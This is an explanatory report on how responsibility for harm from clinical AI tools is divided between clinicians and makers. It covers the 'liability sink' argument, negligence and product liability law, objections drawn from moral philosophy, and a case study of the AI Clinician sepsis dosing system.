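# When a clinician should be relieved of responsibility for a machine's decisions

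## How a decision is divided between clinician and machine, and what responsibility means

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks and recommend treatments, and a few services let software decide cases that no clinician has looked at. In this report, a clinician is anyone who treats patients, most often a doctor or a nurse, and the maker is the company that develops and markets the software. When a decision made with or by AI harms a patient, the patient, a court or a professional regulator may ask who should be held responsible. The clinician is usually the person most directly involved, and often the only one who could have stopped the decision. It is harder to say how much of the decision was the clinician's, so it helps to follow a single case from beginning to end.

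### One decision, step by step

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor whose patient has diabetes and whose clinic uses software that recommends treatment. The decision starts with test results and diagnoses, which go into the electronic record as numbers and codes. The software works only from this record. The doctor can read it too, and can correct an entry she knows to be wrong. She also examines the patient and talks with him, and much of what she learns that way never enters the record. For example, he may dread injections, or live alone and forget meals.

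Next the software processes the data. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which programmers feed in past cases and adjust a large mathematical function until its results match the known answers, rather than writing the medical rules themselves. Verdicchio and Perin explain in *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022) that people can see what goes into such a system and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Even the programmers cannot see this, though they can count how often the system gets the known cases right. The doctor may not know which patients the past cases came from. She also cannot change the process while it runs, as Habli, Lawton and Porter point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), or be sure that its conclusions reflect what she is trying to achieve for the patient.

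Then a recommendation to start insulin appears on the doctor's screen. The screen is the interface, the point where the machine's output reaches the clinician or the clinician's input reaches the machine. Everything before the output appears is on the machine's side. The software's maker chose what the doctor sees there, and could instead have had it show the likely blood results under each treatment without recommending any.

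The doctor now either accepts the machine's recommendation or overrides it with her own decision. She cannot correct a single faulty step in the calculation. As Lawton and colleagues observe, an override largely returns her to ordinary practice without the software, except that she has read its recommendation and may doubt herself because of it. People who work with automated systems tend to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgment, which is known as automation bias.

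In the last step, the doctor prescribes a dose, the patient injects it, and the doctor can then watch the effect and change the dose. She has the most control at this end of the chain and the least in the middle, where the software turned the record into a recommendation. She also knows the least about that middle step. The software, in turn, made its recommendation without anything the patient told her that nobody typed in. This can be called data asymmetry, because the clinician and the machine each have information that the other lacks or cannot use.

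### From decision support to autonomy

The diabetes software is a decision-support system, which gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to the clinician. An autonomous system's decision takes effect without a clinician checking that case first. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* illustrates the difference with two X-ray tools. One shows a radiologist the probability that an image is abnormal, while the other picks out the normal images and writes their reports without involving the radiologist.

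Some systems fall in between. Some make the medical decision but request human input in certain cases, an arrangement that *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* calls partial automation. Others give notice of an action and carry it out unless somebody cancels it.

The American Medical Association draws the lines differently, and its terms are widely used because it publishes the codes American doctors use to bill for their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from the original version. Computer-aided detection on medical images is assistive, an estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries calculated from a CT scan is augmentative, and a retinal imaging test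 that reaches its own conclusion is autonomous. The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a definite diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject it. At Level II, the physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop the software's action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the treatment and continues until a physician intervenes.

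Under the narrower definition of autonomy, Level I is decision support, since a clinician judges every case. Level II could be either decision support or autonomous. An alert is a check if a physician reads and considers it, but not if it arrives while she is busy with another patient. These distinctions apply to a growing number of products. The billing codes included one AI service in 2021, and the panel in charge of them has now accepted 43, according to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

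In Britain, decision support seems likely to remain the norm. Guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. Lawton and colleagues add that makers can bring a system to market faster and more cheaply as support for clinicians than as a diagnostic device. The label "decision support" is therefore a poor guide to how much of the reasoning the software does, and shows only that a professional makes the final decision.

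### Moral blame, legal liability and the regulator

A clinician who makes the final decision can be responsible for it in several senses. Moral blame is the judgment that someone acted wrongly and deserves reproach. Legal liability is an obligation to compensate the injured person, which a court can enforce. Clinicians also answer to a professional regulator, which sets the standards of their profession and can restrict or end their right to practise. Habli and colleagues note that moral accountability can exist without legal liability. The reverse is also possible.

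The law has the most developed rules on responsibility, and individual clinicians are usually held liable through negligence. A person is negligent if they owed someone a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Doctors clearly owe their patients this duty, so most disputes are about whether the doctor fell below the standard and whether that caused the harm. English courts apply the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, under which a doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way and their opinion withstands logical analysis. In most American states, the standard is what a competent physician in the same specialty would have done. Courts in both countries therefore judge a doctor's decision by what other doctors would have done, not by whether it was correct, so a doctor can be wrong without being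 negligent.

How this applies to AI is still largely a matter of informed opinion, because few cases have reached the courts. The fullest British guidance is a statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), written by a member of the statement's expert group, describes it as an account of existing law, not a proposal for reform. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's reading of the statement for clinical cases, says that a doctor who does not sufficiently understand a tool or fails to oversee its output risks a finding of negligence. A radiologist who refuses to use a system that is good at finding tumours may also face criticism. Expert witnesses will have to address how much understanding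 is sufficient when the programmers themselves cannot follow the calculation.

Causation may also be difficult to prove. The patient has to show what would probably have happened with proper care, and it may be impossible to reproduce the output the software would have given if the doctor had used it properly.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's fault. The patient does not have to sue a doctor who cannot afford the damages, but the doctor is not cleared, because the court must first find that the doctor did wrong. Vicarious liability does not extend to software, because AI is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. An NHS hospital trust also owes its patients a separate duty that it cannot delegate. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) relays the taskforce's example of a trust that buys and deploys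 a diagnostic tool. If the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for the defect.

Britain's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, makes a producer pay for damage from a defective product even if the producer was not careless. The patient must still prove the defect, which takes money and expertise when the system is opaque. Software on its own is probably not a "product" under the Act. Clyde & Co suggest that a scanner with built-in AI might count, while a chatbot that a doctor consults might not. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is consulting on changes. The European Union has already rewritten its rules to include software and AI, but only for products that reach the market after the December 2026 deadline (Weightmans, *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*).

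A patient can also sue a maker for ordinary negligence. Mandagere gives the taskforce's example of scan-reading software whose maker knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. Such a maker may owe the patient a duty of care. Unusually, the taskforce treats the difficulty of detecting an error as a reason to consider the maker's liability, not only the clinician's.

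Lawton and colleagues argue that, in practice, the clinician is still an easier target for a claim than the maker, because a claim against her needs less evidence and her employer can pay. She may then try to recover a share from the maker, but she faces the same problems of proof as the patient, and the maker may have excluded such claims by contract. Lawton and colleagues call a person in this position a "liability sink", meaning someone who absorbs legal liability for a system's errors without real control over them. The term is an analogy with the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine.

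A doctor cleared by a court may still have to answer to her regulator. Suppose she relies on a scan-reading tool that responsible colleagues would also have trusted, but the output is wrong and the patient is harmed. If the court agrees that she acted reasonably, the negligence claim fails. Suppose, though, that she noticed the error afterwards and told nobody. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* to report incidents in which a medical device, including software, puts someone at risk. She has therefore still breached a professional duty. The consequences depend on questions that a negligence court would not ask in that form. According to Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns*, they are how serious the concern is, what the context was and how the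 doctor has responded.

Regulators have seen few such cases so far. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the General Medical Council received six AI-related complaints about five doctors in the first half of 2026, and that two complaints from the year before had reached the investigation stage. The regulator of nurses and midwives had received five referrals since the start of 2025.

### Control and knowledge

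Philosophers broadly agree on what moral blame requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out two conditions. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it (the control condition) and knew, or could reasonably have known, what they needed to know (the epistemic condition).

In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. But if there was a sign about the treadmill above the button and he did not bother to read it, most philosophers would say that he has no excuse, because his ignorance was his own fault. His blame then traces back to the earlier moment when he could have informed himself. Habli and colleagues build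 the same exception into both conditions, so that ignorance does not excuse someone if it comes from negligence, nor does loss of control if it comes from recklessness.

Philosophers disagree about what a person must have in mind at the time to be blamed for an act. Some say the person must consciously believe that the act is wrong. Others reply that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds the infant the wrong food still seems blameworthy. The second view demands more of clinicians, since a warning that a doctor heard in training and later forgot could still count against her.

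Habli and colleagues accept that a clinician using a decision-support system meets both conditions of responsibility for the final choice, because she can say yes or no and knows that she is doing so. But the recommendation came from an earlier process that she neither controls nor understands. They conclude that nobody involved, including the developers, robustly meets the traditional conditions of responsibility for what the system decides, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

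Regulators have so far divided responsibility at the point where the doctor receives the machine's output. The General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and expects whoever created, tested or updated the technology to remain responsible for that part. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* likewise leaves doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions. The division becomes unclear when a doctor accepts a recommendation that was already wrong when it reached her, because she has both made her own decision and passed on an error from the machine's side. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and so has a stake in how responsibility is divided, warns in *Closing the AI liability gap* that a doctor risks an allegation of negligence if she rejects good advice and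 a claim for damages if she follows bad advice. This leaves open which decisions on the machine's side the clinician should answer for.

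## An insulin recommendation the doctor cannot check: the argument for relief

The diabetes consultation that Lawton and colleagues describe is a simple case on which to test this. Suppose the doctor accepts the software's recommendation to start insulin, and the advice turns out to be wrong and harms the patient. The argument for relieving her of responsibility has five premises. Lawton and colleagues do not number them or state all of them, but their article depends on something like this:

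1. A person is responsible for an error only if she had enough control over it and knew, or could reasonably have known, what she needed to know.
2. The doctor cannot inspect or change the process that turned the record into a recommendation.
3. Nothing else she had, such as the patient's own account, the record or her medical training, would have revealed the error.
4. She did not bring this position on herself, for example by ignoring the instructions or using the software on patients it was not meant for.
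5. As the law stands, she is still the person most likely to answer for the error, and this harms her.

If the first four premises are true, the doctor is not responsible for the error. The fifth explains why she needs relief at all.

The argument covers one error in one consultation. It does not free clinicians from liability whenever AI plays a part. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper from the group that made the argument, says that clinicians should not be exempt and that the people who design, produce and deploy a system should share the liability.

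### How the doctor becomes a liability sink

A forerunner of this idea is Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system when it fails can similarly absorb the blame, but that this protects the system at the person's expense. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* gives the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner as examples, and adds the safety driver of an Uber test car. All of them had only limited control over the machinery.

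Lawton and colleagues apply Elish's general idea about blame to legal claims, where the doctor ends up liable mainly because she is the easiest person to sue.

If the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low after he starts insulin, he may want compensation. To sue the doctor, his lawyers need the medical notes and an expert witness who will say that no responsible doctor would have prescribed insulin. To sue the maker for a defective product, they have to find a defect in the software and show that it led to the injury through the doctor's decision. Even if the court accepts that the software is a product, the Consumer Protection Act creates two more obstacles. The defect must have existed when the software was supplied, so later updates and anything the system has learned since do not count. The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge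 of the time. Lawton and colleagues say the patient might also sue the hospital, for example if it trained its staff badly. He could conceivably sue the healthcare regulator, but he would first have to show that it owed him a duty of care.

The maker can also point out that a doctor made the final decision. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked possible treatments for each cancer patient. An IBM consultant said that Watson made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do. Smith and colleagues reply that the system was useful only because it could draw conclusions that doctors could not. The company could therefore sell it on that ability and leave the doctor responsible for its mistakes.

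Other lawyers and ethicists expect the same result. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) think courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects. In Australia, the researcher Megan Prictor concludes in Medical Xpress (2022) that a doctor who follows flawed software advice probably cannot pass the liability to the software company.

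These predictions are based on the structure of the law, since hardly any cases have reached the courts. They are also better evidence of who will face a claim than of who will lose it. Under the *Bolam* test, the doctor is not negligent if responsible colleagues would have followed the same recommendation. The patient may then receive no compensation from anyone, which is a different injustice from the one Lawton and colleagues describe.

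Clinicians themselves expect to be liable. For the white paper, Lawton and colleagues ran mock consultations between 21 clinicians and actors playing patients. Some clinicians had to decide whether to start insulin, and others whether to advise a caesarean section. In most consultations they had an imitation AI tool, whose output the researchers had written in advance. When the researchers asked who would be liable if the patient came to harm, several clinicians answered "Me". A separate group of clinicians read the transcripts and named the treating clinician in 30 of 67 answers, more often than anyone else, though fewer than half of their answers blamed the clinician alone. These answers are evidence of what clinicians believe about the law. But a doctor who expects to take the blame may change how she practises to avoid it.

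### What the doctor cannot see, and what the machine cannot

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is about the process inside the software, and premise 3 is about whether the doctor had another way to notice that the result was wrong. The doctor and the software each have data the other lacks, so premise 2 can be true of a case when premise 3 is false.

Lawton and colleagues suppose that a diabetes system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and that the doctor knows little about the training data and is unaware of the problem. She sees the same kind of recommendation for every patient, and neither an affected patient's record nor his answers to her questions will show that the software is unreliable for him. The maker could find the problem by comparing results across thousands of patients, but she sees one patient at a time. Both premises hold, and the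 case for relief is strong.

The argument for relief would be weaker if the maker had warned the doctor. The white paper says makers should tell clinicians what a system is for, where they tested it, what the training data lacked and what threshold it uses to classify a risk as high. A doctor who has read that the software overstates the need for insulin in a particular group can reasonably be expected to remember it. Disclosure therefore shifts some responsibility from the maker to the doctor, which gives the maker a reason to disclose a great deal. But Smith and colleagues foresee that as systems become more complex, the information that explains them will grow until no user could take it all in, leaving the systems as opaque as before. A warning deep inside a long manual should not count as something a busy doctor could reasonably have known.

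The argument for relief fails when the doctor knows something relevant that is missing from the software's data. Suppose the patient mentions that he lives alone and often forgets to eat. The doctor knows that insulin without food can be dangerous, but the software has only the coded record, so its recommendation does not change. That recommendation may be wrong for this patient even if it is reasonable given the record. Premise 3 is then false, and the doctor has a duty to intervene, meaning an obligation to question, override or stop the machine's decision. The hidden calculation does not excuse her, because she did not need to see it to recognise the problem. A clinician in the mock consultations faced a similar problem when the tool gave advice about a birth without taking account of the woman's mental health or her traumatic last delivery.

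A doctor can therefore be responsible for one problem with a recommendation and relieved of responsibility for another. If the software is unreliable for the patient's ethnic group and the patient also forgets meals, the doctor should answer for overlooking the missed meals but not for the software's hidden inaccuracy.

General medical knowledge can also reveal an error whose cause the doctor cannot see. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2019) describes an algorithm for predicting which pneumonia patients could safely go home. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the training data only because hospitals usually sent those patients to intensive care and treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew nothing about the training data could still see that sending an asthmatic home with pneumonia is risky.

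In Pursuit's *Who is at fault when medical software gets it wrong?*, Prictor gives an example, based on a reported case, that ended in a death. A doctor prescribed a drug to a patient who was already taking another in the same category. The software should have flagged the combination, but it did not recognise that the two drugs were in the same category. The existing drug was in the patient's record, and the doctor knew the rule against combining them but had relied on the software to alert her. The software was defective, but premise 3 fails because the doctor already had both facts she needed.

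The hardest cases are those in which the doctor has only a doubt. According to the white paper, most bad advice is likely to be defensible but worse than the alternative. Suppose the doctor would have given diet and exercise another three months, while the software recommends insulin now. She may have noticed something the software missed, or it may have found a pattern she cannot see. As Smith and colleagues point out, she could be wrong whether she accepts the recommendation or overrides it, and she has no access to the reasoning she would need to decide between them.

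Two remarks from the mock consultations suggest that a doctor's discomfort is not much help in telling whether a tool's advice follows clinical guidelines. In one scenario, the researchers had written advice to start insulin, in line with the guidelines. One doctor felt slightly under pressure to follow it and would probably have continued with lifestyle changes without the tool. In another scenario, with a pregnant patient, the advice went against the guidelines. A doctor who disagreed with it also felt uncomfortable and worried about having missed something.

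### A diabetes tool, task by task

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) tried to work out where errors of this kind come from and who has to deal with them. They studied a tool they are developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of developing a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, in the next six months. The clinician reads the prediction during the consultation and treats it as a second opinion. The tool also lists the items in the record that most influenced the prediction, such as the patient's body mass index.

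The researchers first listed the people and organisations involved, including the clinic staff who had entered the training records over many years, the suppliers of programming tools, the developer, the regulators and the clinician. They then drew a diagram linking each one to their tasks and to what those tasks produced. Finally, they went through the diagram with prompt words such as "missing", "late" and "overloaded", and asked how each kind of failure could affect safety. Engineers use a similar method to look for hazards in industrial plants.

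Many of the faults arose during the tool's development. The training records had gaps and too few patients from some groups, and the programming tools might contain bugs. The developer could reduce these problems but could not test the tool exhaustively, because nobody had a formal specification of how it should behave. The remaining errors reached the clinician. Ryan and colleagues publish an extract of seven problems. Two concern the developer's work on tools and data, and the clinician has to deal with the other five by talking to the patient, consulting the tool's explanation, following the patient's progress or giving priority to her own expertise. The researchers suggest that the tool may have increased her burden of risk, because she now makes up for faults that other people introduced. It may also lengthen her consultations.

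Their list also shows a limit to what the clinician can do. When the tool makes a false prediction, one remedy is for her to prioritize her own expertise. The remedy is the same when the prediction is true and she disagrees with it, although it then makes her more likely to reject good advice. She has no separate instructions for the two situations because she cannot tell them apart at the time.

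This is an exercise on paper by the tool's own developers, some of whom also worked on the liability-sink article, so it is not independent support for that article. It does not measure how often clinicians would catch an error or how long they would spend trying. It is useful for the detail it adds to premise 2. Ryan and colleagues would hold a developer who fails to clean up the training data morally responsible for that omission, but they expect other people to hold the clinician to account for the wrong treatment that follows.

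### Content and operation

Five years before the liability-sink article appeared, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges proposed a way to divide responsibility. It said that a clinician might be accountable for using a system incorrectly, but that the people who designed the system and checked its quality must be accountable for harm caused by incorrect content. The Academy based its report on interviews and two focus groups. The proposal has no legal force, but the General Medical Council's current guidance divides responsibility similarly.

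Many cases are easy to sort this way. A hidden inaccuracy for some ethnic groups is a fault of content. Using the software on a child when the maker tested it only on adults is a fault of operation, because that is outside its intended use. Intended use means the patients, setting and purpose for which the maker or regulator has cleared the software.

The case of the patient who forgets his meals is harder to classify. The software handled the record correctly, and the doctor followed the instructions for using it. Her mistake was to apply the advice to this patient. The Academy does not define "operation" precisely, but the term has to include deciding whether the advice suits the patient, because otherwise nobody would be accountable for the mistake.

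The Academy doubted that the line would be easy to draw. A clinician affected by automation bias may end up justifying whatever the machine recommends, and the Academy asked, but did not answer, who would be responsible if she was in effect rubber-stamping its output. On the argument above, she is responsible for failing to check if a proper check would have revealed the machine's error. If no check available to her could have revealed it, her carelessness made no difference to the patient, although a regulator might still criticise her for it.

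Someone also has to establish which kind of fault caused the harm. The Academy noted that a maker may withhold the software to protect its intellectual property and the training data to protect patients' privacy. The doctor's part in the decision is recorded in the medical notes, which investigators can read. Unless the maker has to open its records too, investigators are more likely to find a fault of operation than a fault of content, whichever caused the harm.

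### Four objections

Premise 5 claims that liability harms the doctor, and this can be true even though a hospital usually pays the damages when one of its doctors is negligent. Smith and colleagues argue that a lawsuit can damage a doctor professionally and personally even if she pays nothing. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in harming a patient sometimes suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and that some have killed themselves. Clinicians often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult when nobody can explain the error. The hospital's payment therefore does not justify putting the legal fault on the doctor, though the patient may be compensated either way.

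Compensation paid by the employer also does nothing to make the software safer. Smith and colleagues argue that a maker who is never liable for bad advice has no incentive to improve a product beyond what is profitable. Smith and Fotheringham (2020) had already asked whether it was "fair, just and reasonable" for the clinician to carry the liability, a phrase English judges use when deciding whether to recognise a new duty of care. They argued that makers should owe patients a duty of care as well. They also proposed replacing negligence claims with risk pooling, in which clinicians and makers share the risk through an insurance scheme that compensates injured patients quickly. Lawton and colleagues describe the premiums as actuarially based, so a maker whose product caused more harm would presumably pay more. Pooling would cover the compensation, but the doctor could still face her regulator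 and feel responsible for the harm.

One objection to premise 4 is that the doctor chose to rely on the tool and could have ignored it. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, which the white paper cites, 54% said they would feel confident ignoring a recommendation they disagreed with. Smith and colleagues answer with an imagined case in which the doctor is under pressure to use the tool. The body that advises the NHS on treatments says doctors may use it, and the hospital buys access and expects them to do so. The doctor's insurer expects it too, and the patient asks for it. If the doctor refuses and the patient comes to harm, she will have to explain why she did without a tool that her hospital, her insurer and the patient all wanted her to use.

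This reply is convincing when the hospital supplied the software and the doctor used it as intended. It fails if she consulted a chatbot on her own initiative or skipped the training in which she would have learned the system's limits. Her ignorance then results from an earlier choice, as did that of the man who did not read the sign above the treadmill button. The objection therefore limits premise 4 to certain doctors but does not refute it.

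Doctors also act on blood tests from machines they have never seen, and prescribe drugs whose manufacture they could not inspect. If they need no relief from responsibility in those cases, it is hard to see why they should need it for software. This objection accepts premise 2 but denies that it matters. Lawton and colleagues themselves compare AI with the automatic analysis of heart tracings, whose inner workings the clinician cannot easily examine either.

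The comparison with drugs favours relief. A doctor who correctly prescribes a contaminated drug would not normally be blamed for the contamination. The Academy thought that AI developers resembled drug companies in many respects, and recommended licensing, monitoring after sale and a way to remove unsafe systems. Dental Protection, the name under which the Medical Protection Society supports dentists, asks for clinicians to have the same clarity about defective software as they have about defective physical equipment. A doctor can rely on a drug because other people have tested it, continue to monitor it and will answer for its defects. She should be able to rely in the same way on software that meets the same conditions.

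The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug has the same ingredients for every patient, but Smith and colleagues point out that a system which keeps learning could give a different recommendation tomorrow for a patient whose condition had not changed. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, considers treating AI as another tool, or as a junior doctor whose recommendations a consultant supervises, and warns that neither analogy may fit. A consultant, for example, can ask a junior doctor for reasons. The objection does not refute premise 2, but it does show that opacity alone cannot justify relief, since much of ordinary medicine is opaque to the doctors who practise it.

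The last objection is that people remain responsible for what they do when acting on opaque advice. In one version, a doctor's job is to collect advice from many sources and spot the mistakes in it, so any mistake she misses is her responsibility. This contradicts premise 3. Smith and colleagues reply that the objection assumes she can spot the mistake, when the hospital uses the system because it can process more information than she can. The reply is right about the hidden ethnic inaccuracy, but wrong about the forgotten meals and the asthmatic with pneumonia.

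Another version targets premise 1 and belongs to the wider debate about responsibility gaps. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that when a machine can change its own rules while it is running, nobody has enough control over it to take responsibility for what it does. One of his examples is a system for diagnosing lung cancer that misses as few cancers as possible but raises more false alarms. Some healthy patients then go through needless worry and treatment, and no one seems to be responsible. The example is weaker than the general argument, because somebody designed the system to accept those false alarms and could be asked to defend the choice. Smith and colleagues would also give makers a share of the responsibility, because makers are free not to sell such systems and intend them to affect how patients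 are treated.

A few philosophers, including Lauritz Munch, think a gap in responsibility might be welcome because it avoids unfair blame and can spare people the burden of deciding. Ryan and colleagues, who report this view, reject it because an unexamined gap leaves individuals exposed to blame and prevents anyone from learning from the accident.

Giubilini asks which kind of responsibility is supposed to be missing. He discusses a well-known case in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It is still right for the driver to apologise to the family and explain what happened. According to the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that a stranger has left behind it owes no apology. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people, but nobody has an obligation to guard against vases behind doors. Kiener concludes that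 a person is answerable for an outcome if she helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it, even when she is not to blame.

The doctor who prescribed the insulin meets both of Kiener's conditions, because her prescription contributed to the harm and she owed the patient a duty of care. The objection therefore succeeds against premise 1 as it stands. The premise holds for blame but not for answerability, so the argument can relieve her only of blame. She still has to tell the patient what happened, apologise and treat the injury. She can explain what the software recommended and why she accepted it, but only the maker can find out why the recommendation was wrong.

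## A sepsis dosing system in intensive care: when the duty to intervene remains

Four years before the liability-sink article, Habli and colleagues applied the control and epistemic conditions to a real system, the AI Clinician. Researchers at Imperial College London built it to recommend treatment for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure. Intensive-care doctors raise it with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, but too much or too little of either can kill the patient.

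Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) above 65 millimetres of mercury. They gave at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and added a vasopressor if that was not enough. They now disagree about the target and the balance between the two treatments, so a doctor who receives a recommended dose often has no agreed dose to compare it with.

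### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the system. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program works out which sequence of actions earns the highest reward. The program learned from the past records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, rather than by trying out doses on patients (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023).

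The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and used 48 items from the record to describe the patient at each step. A clustering program then sorted similar descriptions into 750 groups, called states. In each state the system can choose among 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

The program used the records to estimate what tended to happen to patients in each state after each treatment. It scored treatments on what Komorowski and colleagues describe as a scale from –100 to +100, where survival for 90 days raised the score and death lowered it. In a simplified example, a treatment after which 80% of patients survived would score 60 (80 minus 20), and one after which 70% survived would score 40. The real calculation is harder because survival also depends on later doses. The program therefore used a procedure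 called policy iteration. It began with a treatment assigned to each state, calculated the scores, switched to better treatments where it found them, and repeated this until no switch raised the score.

For a new patient, the system finds the matching state every four hours and recommends the treatment with the highest score. It doesn't take earlier states into account, so two patients with the same current readings get the same recommendation even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse, unless one of the 48 items reflects the difference. Habli and colleagues warn that the system could therefore recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice. They also see an advantage in reassessing the patient every four hours, because a busy doctor may leave a treatment unchanged out of inertia.

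In a separate set of patients, Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the system's. In this comparison of past cases, doses may have matched more often in patients who were easier to treat. Critics led by Russell Jeter showed that, under the method used to score the system, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the method scores a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They added that this effect could not explain their system's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. The reply is plausible, but past records cannot settle the matter. The developers wrote that the system was "nowhere near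 ready" for use as a medical device.

Testing in hospitals has been cautious. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "passive evaluation" in Britain. TrialX's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a plan to run the system in two NHS trusts, first hiding its advice from the doctors on duty and then showing it to them in a later stage. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a second real-time study as not yet enrolling. Most of what researchers know about how doctors respond to such advice therefore comes from interviews and simulations.

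### What the final say restores

The doctor meets both conditions for her final decision, but Habli and colleagues call this "only half of the picture", because the system has already interpreted the data for her.

Her control is incomplete because the designers could not specify everything a doctor wants for a patient with sepsis. Patients differ in their other illnesses and in the care they have already had, and new treatments and infections keep appearing. The designers dealt with this by giving the system fewer inputs than a doctor has. For example, nobody can electronically record the fluid a patient loses through sweat and breath, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. A doctor might also dismiss a wildly abnormal blood result as a laboratory error, while the system treats it as real. She can refuse the dose in both cases, but refusing does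 not change how the system processes the data, so it may make the same recommendation four hours later.

Her knowledge is also incomplete, both because the software is opaque and because sepsis care changes over time. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) contains 129 guideline statements, 46 of them on matters that the previous edition did not address, whereas the AI Clinician learned from patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. If she disagrees with a dose, the system's recommendation may be better than current practice, or it may reflect how clinicians treated sepsis in an earlier decade.

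Habli and colleagues conclude that having the final say leaves the doctor with a dilemma. The system adds little if she works out her own dose every time, but if she accepts its dose blindly, she has even less control and knowledge than before, and a patient could reasonably ask why she followed it.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In practice, doctors do not always choose between these extremes. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 intensive-care clinicians from an American academic hospital system. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and called it "Sepsis-AI", in case anyone knew the original. Each clinician reviewed the records of four real patients while thinking aloud, and decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluids and the vasopressor. They had no advice for the first patient, but for the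 other three they saw the system's recommendation, at first alone and later with an explanation or a ranking of alternatives. The researchers chose moments when the system disagreed with what doctors had most often done.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, although it made some of them less confident. Twelve negotiated with it by taking the fluid recommendation without the vasopressor, changing the amount, or delaying part of the treatment to see whether the rest worked. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation in full, depending on how sure they were of their own view. The other two, both senior doctors, trusted the system enough to accept at least part of its advice every time. Overall, the clinicians' choices matched the system's 42% of the time when they could see its advice and 33% when they could not.

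Eleven of the clinicians said they would want to go to the bedside for information the system did not have. They would examine the patient, use ultrasound, or raise the patient's legs, a quick test of whether more fluid would help. Others mentioned how ill the patient looked. One said a doctor at the bedside could get one or two better pieces of data than the algorithm had. The study could not test this because the clinicians, like the system, were working only from the record.

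Clinicians also objected to the form of the advice. One recommended dose was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several would not commit to four hours of a risky treatment without checking its effect sooner.

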